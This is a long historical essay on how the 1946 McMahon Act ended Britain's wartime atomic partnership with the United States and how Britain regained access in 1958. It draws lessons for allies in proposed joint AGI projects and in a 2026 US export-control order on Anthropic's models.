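# The 1946 McMahon Act as a Warning to Allies in Joint AI Projects

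## How did Britain join the American bomb project and then lose its place?

Britain merged its atomic bomb work into the American project in 1943. Three years later, the McMahon Act, formally the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, put atomic energy in the United States under civilian control. The Act also cut Britain off from the project by barring the sharing of secret atomic information, even with allies.

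People who plan joint work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work that people can do, cite the episode as a warning. They worry about the risk to a junior partner in a joint AGI project, one that several governments sponsor and oversee. A junior partner is a country that contributes to the project but does not control its main sites, materials or laws. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a version that several countries would share.

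### Britain's early lead

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Other physicists had assumed it would take tons. The British government formed a group of senior scientists, the MAUD Committee, to test the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. Churchill and his military chiefs had accepted the report by September. The historian Andrew Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire the bomb. The project took the deliberately misleading name Tube Alloys.

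American work at this point was scattered and slow. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the US government's uranium committee, had locked the British reports in a safe. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, flew over in August 1941 to find out why nobody was acting on them, and urged every American scientist he could reach to take them seriously. On 9 October President Roosevelt approved a larger American effort. Two days later he wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate the work or even conduct it jointly.

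Britain's bargaining power was highest in those weeks, but Churchill did not reply until December, when he offered assurances of goodwill but no joint project. British officials doubted American security and feared that the United States would retreat into isolation after the war. Brown adds that they felt ahead in the science and that imperial pride blinded them to the economics. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that whoever owned a uranium separation plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and he did not want to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour. His warning fairly described what later happened, but acting on it meant building the plant in Britain, and wartime Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers.

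### The restriction of 1943

Within a year the United States had overtaken Britain. It entered the war in December 1941, funding for the bomb grew rapidly, and the US Army took over what became the Manhattan Project. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, told Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should merge its project with the American one while it still had something to offer.

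Vannevar Bush and James Conant, Roosevelt's chief science advisers, had already decided they no longer needed British help. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought the Americans were doing ninety percent of the work and saw no reason to share more than necessary. American officials also suspected that the industrialists in Tube Alloys, several of them from the chemical firm ICI, wanted American knowledge for a profitable post-war industry. In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to share only information that Britain could use during the war.

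By early 1943 the Americans had stopped sharing information on heavy water production, electromagnetic separation of uranium, the properties of plutonium, fast neutron reactions and bomb design. Britain retaliated by holding back its scientists, and the Americans then ended the exchange altogether.

Tube Alloys estimated what it would need to go on alone. A separation plant would cost up to £50 million to build, after up to £3 million of research. A plutonium reactor would have to be built in Canada and would take up to five years. The whole programme would need about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel, and would probably come too late for the war in Europe. The directorate unanimously advised approaching the Americans again first. Churchill wrote to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins on 27 February and again on 20 March, as the US State Department's *List of papers* shows.

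British persistence and a change in American needs both helped to restore the exchange. By March 1943 Bush and Conant had concluded that James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, and one or two other British scientists could contribute enough to justify showing them weapon secrets. The company building the American gaseous diffusion plant also wanted British comments on its design. Churchill raised the matter with Roosevelt in May, and in July he assured Stimson and Bush that Britain wanted nuclear weapons after the war and had no commercial aims. Roosevelt ordered Bush to renew the exchange.

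### The terms of the Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which has a preamble and five articles, on 19 August 1943. According to the preamble, as reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two countries were pooling their work to win "the present War", and the United States had borne the greater expense.

1. Neither country would ever use the weapon against the other.
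2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over the American bomb, and it was the one article that troubled Stimson. Britain gave its consent on 4 July 1945 for the attacks on Japan.
3. Neither would pass information to third parties except by mutual consent. Britain ran into trouble here in 1944, when the Americans learned that it had secretly agreed to share nuclear information with France in return for the use of French patents. Britain broke its word to France to satisfy them.
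4. The US president would set the terms on which Britain shared in any post-war industrial or commercial advantages. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president thought fair.
5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle questions of interpretation.

The fifth article also set the rules for exchanging information, which guaranteed less exchange as the work moved closer to large-scale production. Members of the committee and their immediate advisers would share everything. Scientists in the two countries would have "full and effective" exchange if they worked on the same part of the project. Those designing and operating large plants would have only ad hoc arrangements, where these would speed up the bomb.

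General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used the gaps to confine the partners to separate parts of the work. The Montreal Laboratory, a joint British and Canadian centre for reactor research, received no data from the American production reactors and no information on plutonium chemistry. The Combined Policy Committee met only eight times in two years. Even so, Britain had given up a stalled programme and joined a working one. Four members of the British mission became group leaders at Los Alamos, where the bomb was developed, and later took what they learned back to Britain.

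Very few people knew of the agreement. Congress did not, and the British War Cabinet heard only that some arrangement existed. Churchill and Clement Attlee, his wartime deputy, more or less agreed on this in an exchange recorded in Hansard for 13 April 1954.

### Promises for peacetime

The Quebec Agreement did not settle whether technical exchange would continue after the war. Churchill tried to resolve this at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, on 19 September 1944. The Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire, as reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), promised full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". This was the clearest promise Britain ever received, but almost nobody in Washington knew about it. Roosevelt died in April 1945. When a British representative mentioned the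 document that June, American officials could not find their copy, and Groves questioned whether the British photocopy was genuine. The original was found years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone had thought tube alloys were related to naval guns or boilers.

Attlee, by now prime minister, went to Washington in November 1945 to settle matters with President Truman. Time magazine reported that the British government was willing, even anxious, to be the junior partner in an alliance with the United States. On 15 November Truman read out a public declaration with Attlee, Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King and congressional leaders beside him (Truman Library, 1945). The Washington declaration called for a United Nations commission to control atomic energy and for scientific exchange in the meantime.

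The three leaders signed a second, secret paper on 16 November. In it, they said they wanted "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy and asked the Combined Policy Committee to recommend arrangements. A longer memorandum by Groves and Anderson limited "full and effective" cooperation to basic scientific research.

Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how the committee failed to agree on the arrangements. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the American members asked whether they should help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also pointed out that the United Nations Charter might require them to register a new agreement, which would make it public during negotiations on international control.

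The talks deadlocked in April 1946. Truman told Attlee that he had never understood the November paper to oblige the United States to help Britain build and run a plutonium plant. Attlee replied that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to the results. He asked Canada to support his reading, but King declined, according to correspondence from the US State Department (1946).

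### How the McMahon bill changed in Congress

The United States meanwhile needed a law to replace the Army's wartime control. The first attempt, the May–Johnson bill of October 1945, alarmed scientists, who feared military domination and objected to prison terms of up to ten years for security breaches. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced an alternative on 20 December 1945. It proposed a full-time civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and a section titled "Dissemination of Information" left some room for scientific exchange with other countries.

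On 16 February 1946, while the bill was still in committee, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector in Canada, had exposed a spy network. Groves told the senators in closed session that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal Laboratory, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. Conservative members of Congress then toughened the bill, and its section titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

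The new section created a legal category called restricted data, which covered information on atomic weapons, on fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb or reactor) and on the use of that material to produce power, including civilian power. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, whatever its origin, unless the Commission released it. The law made no exception for the countries whose scientists had produced some of the data. Scientists had fought the first bill partly over a ten-year sentence, but the bill they preferred now allowed the death penalty for disclosure.

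The Senate passed the McMahon Act by voice vote on 1 June 1946, and the House passed it by 265 to 79 on 20 July. Truman signed it on 1 August, and it took effect on 1 January 1947. Some British scientists lost access to papers they had written days before.

### Did Congress act out of ignorance?

In the best-known account, Congress cut Britain off because it had not been told about the Quebec Agreement. This account rests on what Churchill told the House of Commons on 5 April 1954, as recorded in Hansard. He said that he had shown Senator McMahon the agreement, and that McMahon immediately replied that if he and his colleagues had known of it, "there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard misspells the name). On 14 April 1954, also in Hansard, Churchill dated the meeting to 8 January 1952, at the British Embassy in Washington.

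Churchill is the only source for the remark. McMahon had died in July 1952, and Churchill was using the story to blame Attlee's government for losing the partnership. He supported it with a public statement by McMahon, which he said dated from Britain's successful atomic test in Australia, but that test took place in October, after McMahon's death. The statement refers to a British explosion as a future event, so Churchill probably misdated a genuine text from earlier that year.

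McMahon's public statement is also more cautious than his private remark. He said publicly that nobody had disclosed the wartime agreements to him and his colleagues when they framed the law, and that Congress might now rethink the situation. He did not say that there would have been no Act if they had known. It is therefore well supported that he didn't know about the agreements in 1946, but the claim that knowing would have stopped the Act rests on Churchill's memory of a conversation.

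Later events count against that claim. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947. Its members were furious that Britain held a veto over the use of American weapons and pressed Truman to get rid of it. An earlier disclosure might have won Britain an exemption, but it might equally have started the quarrel over the veto sooner.

Attlee could hardly have told Congress about the secret agreement himself. He answered Churchill in 1954 that he had had no reason to suspect that the Truman administration had not told senators about it, and his colleague Herbert Morrison asked whether Attlee should have broken faith by publishing it. According to Truman's recollections, printed in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Attlee did fear in the spring of 1946 that the bill would bar disclosure even to Britain. After the Senate vote he sent Truman a long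 protest urging that the wartime partnership continue, summarised in NonProArchive (2023). But because the agreement was secret, he could appeal only to the president, and the decision now lay with Congress.

### Other explanations, and the charge of betrayal

The Canadian spy case explains the timing and severity of the secrecy clauses better than it explains the break with Britain. Brown notes that Truman, Attlee and King already knew of the spy network when they met in November 1945 and promised cooperation anyway. Publicity about the case in February 1946 changed the mood in Congress. But the Americans had restricted information three years before Nunn May's spying became known, and Truman's refusal in April 1946 rested on his interpretation of the November paper.

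An American wish to keep the atomic monopoly fits the longer record. Roitto (2015), a dissertation on British atomic policy, finds that the Americans seem to have used "atomic diplomacy" against Britain to strengthen their own post-war position. The pattern of cooperation supports this reading. Joint purchasing of uranium, which benefited the United States, continued without a break, while the exchange of information on atomic plants, which would have benefited Britain, stopped. Attlee complained about this imbalance.

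The promises were loosely worded, which made it easy for Truman to refuse. Attlee could take "full and effective cooperation" to include blueprints, while Truman could take it to mean basic science, and the memorandum that Anderson had signed supported Truman's reading. The promises' legal form was even weaker, because the Quebec Agreement was an executive agreement, which a US president can make without the Senate consent that a treaty requires. Congress could still pass a law that contradicted it, and Truman had to obey the McMahon Act once it was in force.

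Britain had good reason for resentment. It had handed over its early research, sent its best physicists and given up any wartime project of its own. In return, Roosevelt had promised that collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries agreed to end it. The United States ended it without Britain's agreement. Truman signed the Act less than nine months after signing the November paper, when he had already received Attlee's protest.

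The opposing argument is that Britain never had an enforceable promise. The Quebec Agreement's information clauses served a wartime purpose, and even during the war they did not guarantee information about plants. Roosevelt and Churchill made the Hyde Park promise in private, and Roosevelt died within a year. The November paper only asked a committee for recommendations. Churchill told Parliament that because the Quebec Agreement was secret, the question of ratifying it "did not arise" in either country.

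Roosevelt made a plain promise at Hyde Park, and "betrayal" is a fair word for what became of it, but America's changing need for British help explains more of what happened. Washington restricted the exchange of information in 1942 and 1943, when British help seemed unnecessary, and restored it when Chadwick and his colleagues became useful. By 1946 the bomb existed, and the United States needed only uranium from Britain.

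### The modus vivendi of January 1948

The two governments resumed negotiations because of uranium. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, they split new ore equally, most of it from the Belgian Congo. British stocks piled up unused while the American weapons programme ran short. Britain had secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and late that year it sent negotiators to Washington with orders not to give up any of the stockpile.

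Britain, the United States and Canada recorded new terms on 7 January 1948 in a modus vivendi, an informal interim arrangement that needed no Senate vote. It superseded the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's right of consent to the use of the bomb. The United States received all the uranium ore produced in the Congo for two years and a claim on most of the British stockpile of about 3,200 tons. Britain kept enough ore for its current operations.

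In return, Britain received technical information in nine agreed areas, including the design of reactors that burn natural uranium and use the heat. The president's say over British commercial development lapsed with the rest of the Quebec Agreement. Churchill claimed in 1954 that Attlee had given up Britain's military rights to gain this commercial freedom, but Attlee denied making such a bargain.

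Britain received a modest exchange of information in return. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the Joint Committee that the exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the Americans stood to learn more than they gave. Each item also had to be lawful under the McMahon Act, and Arneson identified this requirement as the main reason Britain received less than it wanted. Full exchange on weapons did not resume until 1958.

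## How did Britain get back in, and at what cost?

### The decision of January 1947

British planning for a national bomb began before the McMahon Act. Officials drew up contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945, and that December a small committee of ministers under Attlee approved a reactor and a processing plant. The chiefs of staff recommended in July 1946 that Britain acquire the weapon. Ministers formally decided to do so on 8 January 1947, at a secret meeting without the principal economic ministers. Parliament heard of the decision sixteen months later.

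By January 1947 the United Nations talks on international control were making no progress, and the Act had overridden the wartime promises. According to Brown, Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told the meeting that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Brown also places Bevin's better-known remark, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it", at this meeting, but Bevin probably made it the previous October, when ministers were arguing over the cost of a uranium enrichment plant. Brown attributes the British programme to distrust of the United States and the wish to remain a great power, as well as to the Soviet threat.

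British scientists, including William Penney, who now directed bomb design, had returned from Los Alamos with a good knowledge of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The first British device was of the same general type. The scientists knew much less about producing plutonium, because Groves had kept that work from them. The engineer Christopher Hinton therefore had to develop reactors and a separation plant at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, as well as a uranium metal plant and later an enrichment plant. When a new Atomic Energy Authority took over the atomic programme in 1954, more than 20,000 staff moved to it. Some of them worked on civil power, but the number gives an idea of how much effort it took Britain to go alone.

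### Attempts to reopen the exchange, 1949–1956

In 1949 the United States offered Britain American-made bombs if it would curtail its own programme. Britain could have had weapons well before its target date of late 1952, but the Americans would have stored in Britain only the components that war plans required and kept the rest in North America. The British replied that depending on others for such a weapon was not "compatible with our status as a first-class power". They offered instead to limit their programme in return for American bombs. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly, and Britain pressed for complete collaboration.

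The British proposal already had powerful opponents, including Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and two leading senators, when Klaus Fuchs was exposed as a Soviet spy. Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, was head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. He confessed to giving the Soviet Union information on both fission and hydrogen bombs, and British police arrested him on 2 February 1950. The talks then collapsed, and Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that they went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time". Brown thinks a joint programme was unlikely even before the arrest.

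Bruno Pontecorvo, another Harwell physicist, disappeared to the Soviet Union in October 1950. Donald Maclean, a diplomat who had sat on the Combined Policy Committee, defected in 1951. American opponents of sharing could now cite British security failures as well as the law.

Britain meanwhile carried new risks with little say over them. American bombers had been stationed there since 1948, and no explicit agreement governed their use. Britain had given up its right of consent in the modus vivendi. The Americans also did not show Britain their strategic air plan, which made it hard to plan any defence against Soviet retaliation.

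Churchill returned to office in October 1951, hoping to shame the Truman administration into giving Britain a reasonable share. His visit to Washington in January 1952 achieved nothing tangible. On 3 October 1952 Britain exploded a plutonium device off Western Australia in Operation Hurricane, with a yield equivalent to about 25,000 tons of TNT. Britain became the third nuclear power, and its officials hoped that this would restore the partnership. Four weeks later the United States tested the first true hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off a much larger fusion explosion. Britain was again years behind, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw little to gain from sharing.

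President Eisenhower called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation". After the Soviet Union tested a weapon with a fusion component in August 1953, he told Congress that the law was obsolete. Congress replaced it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Eisenhower (1954) explained in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* that allies could now receive data for training in the use of atomic weapons, defending against them and judging an aggressor's capabilities. The new Act did not let allies receive weapon design information, which Britain wanted most. In July 1954, shortly before Eisenhower signed the Act, Churchill's cabinet had decided to build a hydrogen bomb. According to Brown, the British thought that only such a weapon could both deter the Soviet Union and restrain the United States.

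Even a friendly president could give Britain only limited help. In June 1956 Eisenhower's administration agreed to share submarine reactor technology with Britain. Members of the Joint Committee questioned whether the 1954 Act allowed it and whether British security was good enough. With an election approaching, Eisenhower withdrew the offer.

### From Sputnik to the Mutual Defence Agreement

Relations between Britain and the United States reached their post-war low in autumn 1956, when the United States refused to support the British and French attack on Egypt during the Suez crisis. They were recovering by March 1957, when Eisenhower and the new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met in Bermuda and discussed basing American missiles in Britain.

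The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, shocking Americans who had assumed their technology kept them safe. On 10 October Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?", and suggested pooling their efforts. A reactor at Windscale caught fire the same day. Macmillan feared the accident would help opponents of cooperation, and he later had spare copies of the accident report destroyed.

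Macmillan went to Washington later that month. In the declaration that ended the talks, printed in Hansard (1957), Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act to permit "close and fruitful collaboration" with scientists from Britain and "other friendly countries". Strauss, by now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had long resisted sharing. He and Edwin Plowden, who ran the British Atomic Energy Authority, led a study group on nuclear cooperation, and their good working relationship helped to change Strauss's mind.

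Britain had been trying to detonate a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific since the spring of 1957, but its first attempts had fallen short. Grapple X succeeded on 8 November, with a yield of 1.8 megatons. Grapple Y, on 28 April 1958, yielded about 3 megatons, most of it from fusion.

Eisenhower wanted freedom to cooperate with all the NATO allies. His officials disagreed about how much to offer, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that favouring Britain would cause trouble with the others. Strauss doubted that the Joint Committee would accept a plain proposal to share hydrogen bomb secrets, and advised drafting the amendments vaguely. At hearings in January 1958, members asked pointed questions about the spread of nuclear weapons and objected to a plan to pay Britain $30 a gram for plutonium that cost $12 to make.

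The House narrowed the bill and passed it on 19 June, and Eisenhower signed it on 2 July. The final text, Congress's *Public Law 85-479* (1958), lets the United States exchange restricted data on atomic weapons with another nation only if that nation "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The same condition applies to transfers of non-nuclear weapon parts and nuclear material for weapons. An ally must also be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence, and the president must find that the cooperation does not pose an unreasonable risk. Transfers of weapon design data and weapon material must also be necessary to improve the ally's own capability.

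Congress wanted to help an ally that already had the bomb without helping anyone else get it. Only Britain qualified, because it had been testing fission weapons for nearly six years, had just tested hydrogen bombs, and had its own laboratories, plants and bombers. Allies without nuclear weapons could receive information for planning and training, much as they could under the 1954 Act.

The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after the amendment became law. The agreement had to go before Congress, which could have blocked it, and it took effect on 4 August. Unlike the Quebec Agreement, its outline was public and it rested on a law Congress had passed for the purpose.

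Weapon designers from both countries met in Washington in late August. The Americans described nine of their weapons and the British seven of theirs. Macmillan wrote in his diary that Britain was in some respects as advanced as the Americans, or more so. American officials saw no British weapon they wanted to adopt whole, though some British developments interested them. They also noted that the British had done little to make their weapons "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at one point in the explosive would not set off a nuclear explosion. John Corner, a senior British designer, estimated that his side gained two years of knowledge.

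### Did the British bomb win back access?

These events suggest that an excluded ally can win back its place by building the technology itself. The wording of the 1958 amendment is good evidence for this, because Britain could not have met its condition without a weapons programme. Members of Congress also had less reason to raise their old objection about British leaks once the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead and Britain had worked out the hydrogen bomb for itself.

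The order of events complicates the lesson. Operation Hurricane brought no change in American law. The limited opening of 1954 followed a Soviet test and was available even to allies without a bomb. In October 1957, two weeks before Grapple X, Eisenhower promised to seek the decisive amendment, although none of Britain's attempts at a hydrogen bomb had yet fully worked. The administration therefore moved when it did because of Sputnik and the wish for allied unity, while British capability explains why Congress made an exception for Britain but not for other allies.

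Sputnik also gave an opening to people who already opposed the McMahon Act. Eisenhower had disliked it for years. British officials told the historian John Baylis that many American scientists, defence and intelligence officials and politicians agreed with him, and worked with their British counterparts to get the Act repealed. These officials were privately recalling events they took part in and may have overstated their own influence, but the friendly relations between Strauss and Plowden fit their account.

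It is harder to tell whether Britain needed the hydrogen bomb as well as the atomic bomb. The amendment mentions only "atomic weapons", and Britain had been making those since 1952. Congress might have accepted that record after Sputnik even if Grapple X had failed. But the hydrogen bomb gave the Americans something to learn from the exchange, and it removed any doubt that Britain met the "substantial progress" condition.

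### Canada and France

Canada had also been a wartime partner, but it never built a bomb. A note in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1959) shows that the Joint Committee considered a defence agreement with Canada in 1959, together with agreements for Turkey, Greece, the Netherlands and West Germany. Canada's wartime contribution did not exempt it from the "substantial progress" condition, so it could not receive weapon design data. This mattered less to Canada than it would have to Britain, because Canada did not want a bomb of its own. Past partnership alone did not bring full access, but Canada's case cannot show how the United States would have treated a partner without a bomb that pressed hard for one.

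France is a better test because it did build a bomb. Its relations with Washington were difficult from the start. On 5 July 1958, two days after the British agreement, Eisenhower's Secretary of State met Charles de Gaulle, who had just returned to power. De Gaulle insisted that France control any nuclear weapons on its soil, including those meant for American forces. That evening, an American diplomat told a senior French official that US law made this impossible, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958).

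A year later NATO secretary general Paul-Henri Spaak believed that Washington was ready to offer France the same nuclear cooperation as Britain. The telegram of July 1959 called this "entirely incorrect" and warned that it could mislead de Gaulle. It added that the Joint Committee had just reaffirmed its strict definition of substantial progress. The United States did agree that year to supply enriched uranium for a land-based French submarine reactor.

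France tested its first two atomic devices in February and April 1960. On 11 April French officials asked John McCone, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, whether the tests made France eligible. The U.S. State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960) records his answer that the law and the committee's report on it ruled out help with weapon design. He also saw no advantage in sending Americans to inspect French progress, and said help with testing would undermine the disarmament talks in Geneva. He left open the possibility of supplying enriched uranium for weapons later.

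The agreement France signed in July 1961 covered defence planning, training, the assessment of enemy capabilities and compatible delivery systems. It excluded atomic weapons, their non-nuclear parts and nuclear material. Although France had tested a bomb, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961) describes the agreement as similar to earlier ones with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, none of which had a bomb.

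The comparison is imperfect because France in 1960 had far less experience with weapons than Britain had in 1958, so a purely technical standard might have excluded it at first. But three presidents also refused atomic cooperation because they distrusted de Gaulle's foreign policy and feared that a French bomb would encourage German ones, according to the news site Seed Daily, reporting on declassified documents. President Nixon changed course after 1969, concluding that the United States could not stop the French programme and might gain leverage by helping it.

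Nixon's officials secretly helped the French through "negative guidance", in which the French described what they planned to do and the Americans indicated whether they were on the wrong track. History News Network dates the start of the programme to 1970–71, about ten years after the first French test. The Wilson Center's *Meeting with M. Conze of France, November 24, 1975* (1975) records an American official telling his French counterpart that he could not approve help with one part of a weapon design because of the Atomic Energy Act. French capability did eventually bring American help, but on a smaller scale than Britain received.

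### Dependence on American weapons

Britain began to rely on American designs almost at once. It adapted the American W28 warhead as Red Snow. The American design was lighter, needed less fissile material, and cut the cost of a British hydrogen bomb from £1.2 million to £500,000. Macmillan told Parliament that an amendment of May 1959 allowed Britain to buy weapon components other than warheads and let the two countries exchange nuclear materials (Hansard, 1959). Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium. It received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, much of which fuelled its submarines, and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons.

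The risks of relying on the United States became clear over delivery systems. In 1960 Britain cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from bombers. The Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt in late 1962, which left Britain without the weapon it had counted on. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau, in the Bahamas, that December and persuaded him to sell Britain submarine-launched Polaris missiles. In return, Britain assigned its Polaris force to NATO, except where its supreme national interests were at stake. The two countries signed the sales agreement in April 1963. Trident, another American missile, replaced Polaris in the 1990s.

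Britain builds its own submarines and warheads, and it can decide to fire without American permission. It still depends on the United States for the missiles, and the National Audit Office found that most of the spending on developing and producing the Trident warhead was there. From 1962 Britain also tested its weapons underground in Nevada, and those tests stopped when President George H. W. Bush halted testing in October 1992. In 1949 ministers had refused to depend on another country for such an important weapon. By the 1960s Britain had accepted much of that dependence, though on better terms than the Americans had offered in 1949, because it kept its own warheads and the knowledge to make them.

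The "substantial progress" condition remains in force in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, and the Mutual Defence Agreement is also still in force. For decades the two governments had to renew the agreement's provisions on transfers of material and equipment at intervals. An amendment that took effect on 14 November 2024 removed that requirement and extended the agreement indefinitely.

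## How has the episode been applied to AI, and does the comparison hold?

### The Quebec Agreement as a model

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, proposed Britain's wartime partnership as a model for AI in "The Project", a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The leading American companies would merge their efforts, and democratic allies would join a coalition that "might look like the Quebec Agreement". Britain would contribute the AI lab DeepMind, while Japan and South Korea would offer their place in the chip supply chain and other NATO countries their industry. Countries outside the coalition would get only the peaceful benefits and would have to give up their own superintelligence projects.

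Aschenbrenner wanted the allies for their talent and resources, and as a check on how the United States used its new power. In this part of the essay, he does not mention that Congress cut Britain off in 1946 or that Britain gave up its right of consent two years later.

Aschenbrenner's plan would put the allies in much the same position. The computing clusters would all be in the United States, under American law, like the separation plant that Cherwell warned about. Aschenbrenner also expects AI to do most of AI researchers' work, so British researchers could no longer be needed just as the project succeeded. Japan and South Korea might keep their influence longer, because the project would still need chips, much as the American bomb programme still needed uranium from the Congo after the war.

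He does draw one lesson from the 1940s. Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's leading officials. He does not suggest that Congress approve the pact with the allies, although the lack of that approval left Britain exposed in 1946. A country invited to join on these terms would have to consider that the leading partner might share while it needs help and stop once it has succeeded.

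### The order of June 2026

Nobody has yet tested that warning on a joint AGI project. But in 2026 America's allies learned how quickly the US government could cut off their access to American companies' AI.

The dispute concerned two frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 June. They shared one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

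On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed both models under export control, a legal limit on passing goods, software or technical information to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered the company's foreign employees, and Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

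The government had learned of a reported security flaw in Fable 5. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that Anthropic had refused to hold the models back. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that rival models could do the same things.

The order made no exception for allies. AISI lost access, and so did Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The European Union lost an offer of access to Mythos that it had received days earlier, after weeks of negotiation.

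Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, spent the weekend asking Washington to exempt Britain. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this. Another official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 member, would be "completely illogical", in a report reproduced by the Awesome Capital blog post *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they agree, and Britain never received an exemption. At the G7 summit that week, leaders and Lutnick discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would have let allied countries or companies back in, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

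Americans got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which foreign organisations could use Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, report malicious use, and work with the government on rules for its future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

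### The dispute over British testing

AISI's access was in doubt again by the autumn. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to give the institute its latest model for testing. According to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that draws on Politico and The Telegraph, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers later that month to stop giving AISI new models before release. The White House argued that American agencies should test American developers' models first. The article says the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new model, Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had turned AISI away at least once before the reported date of the White House request, so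 either the company had its own reasons or the White House had made its wishes known earlier.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The White House and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British government has since partly supported the story. In a written answer on 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". He did not say which models, or how long before release the institute receives them.

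### The Economist's comparison

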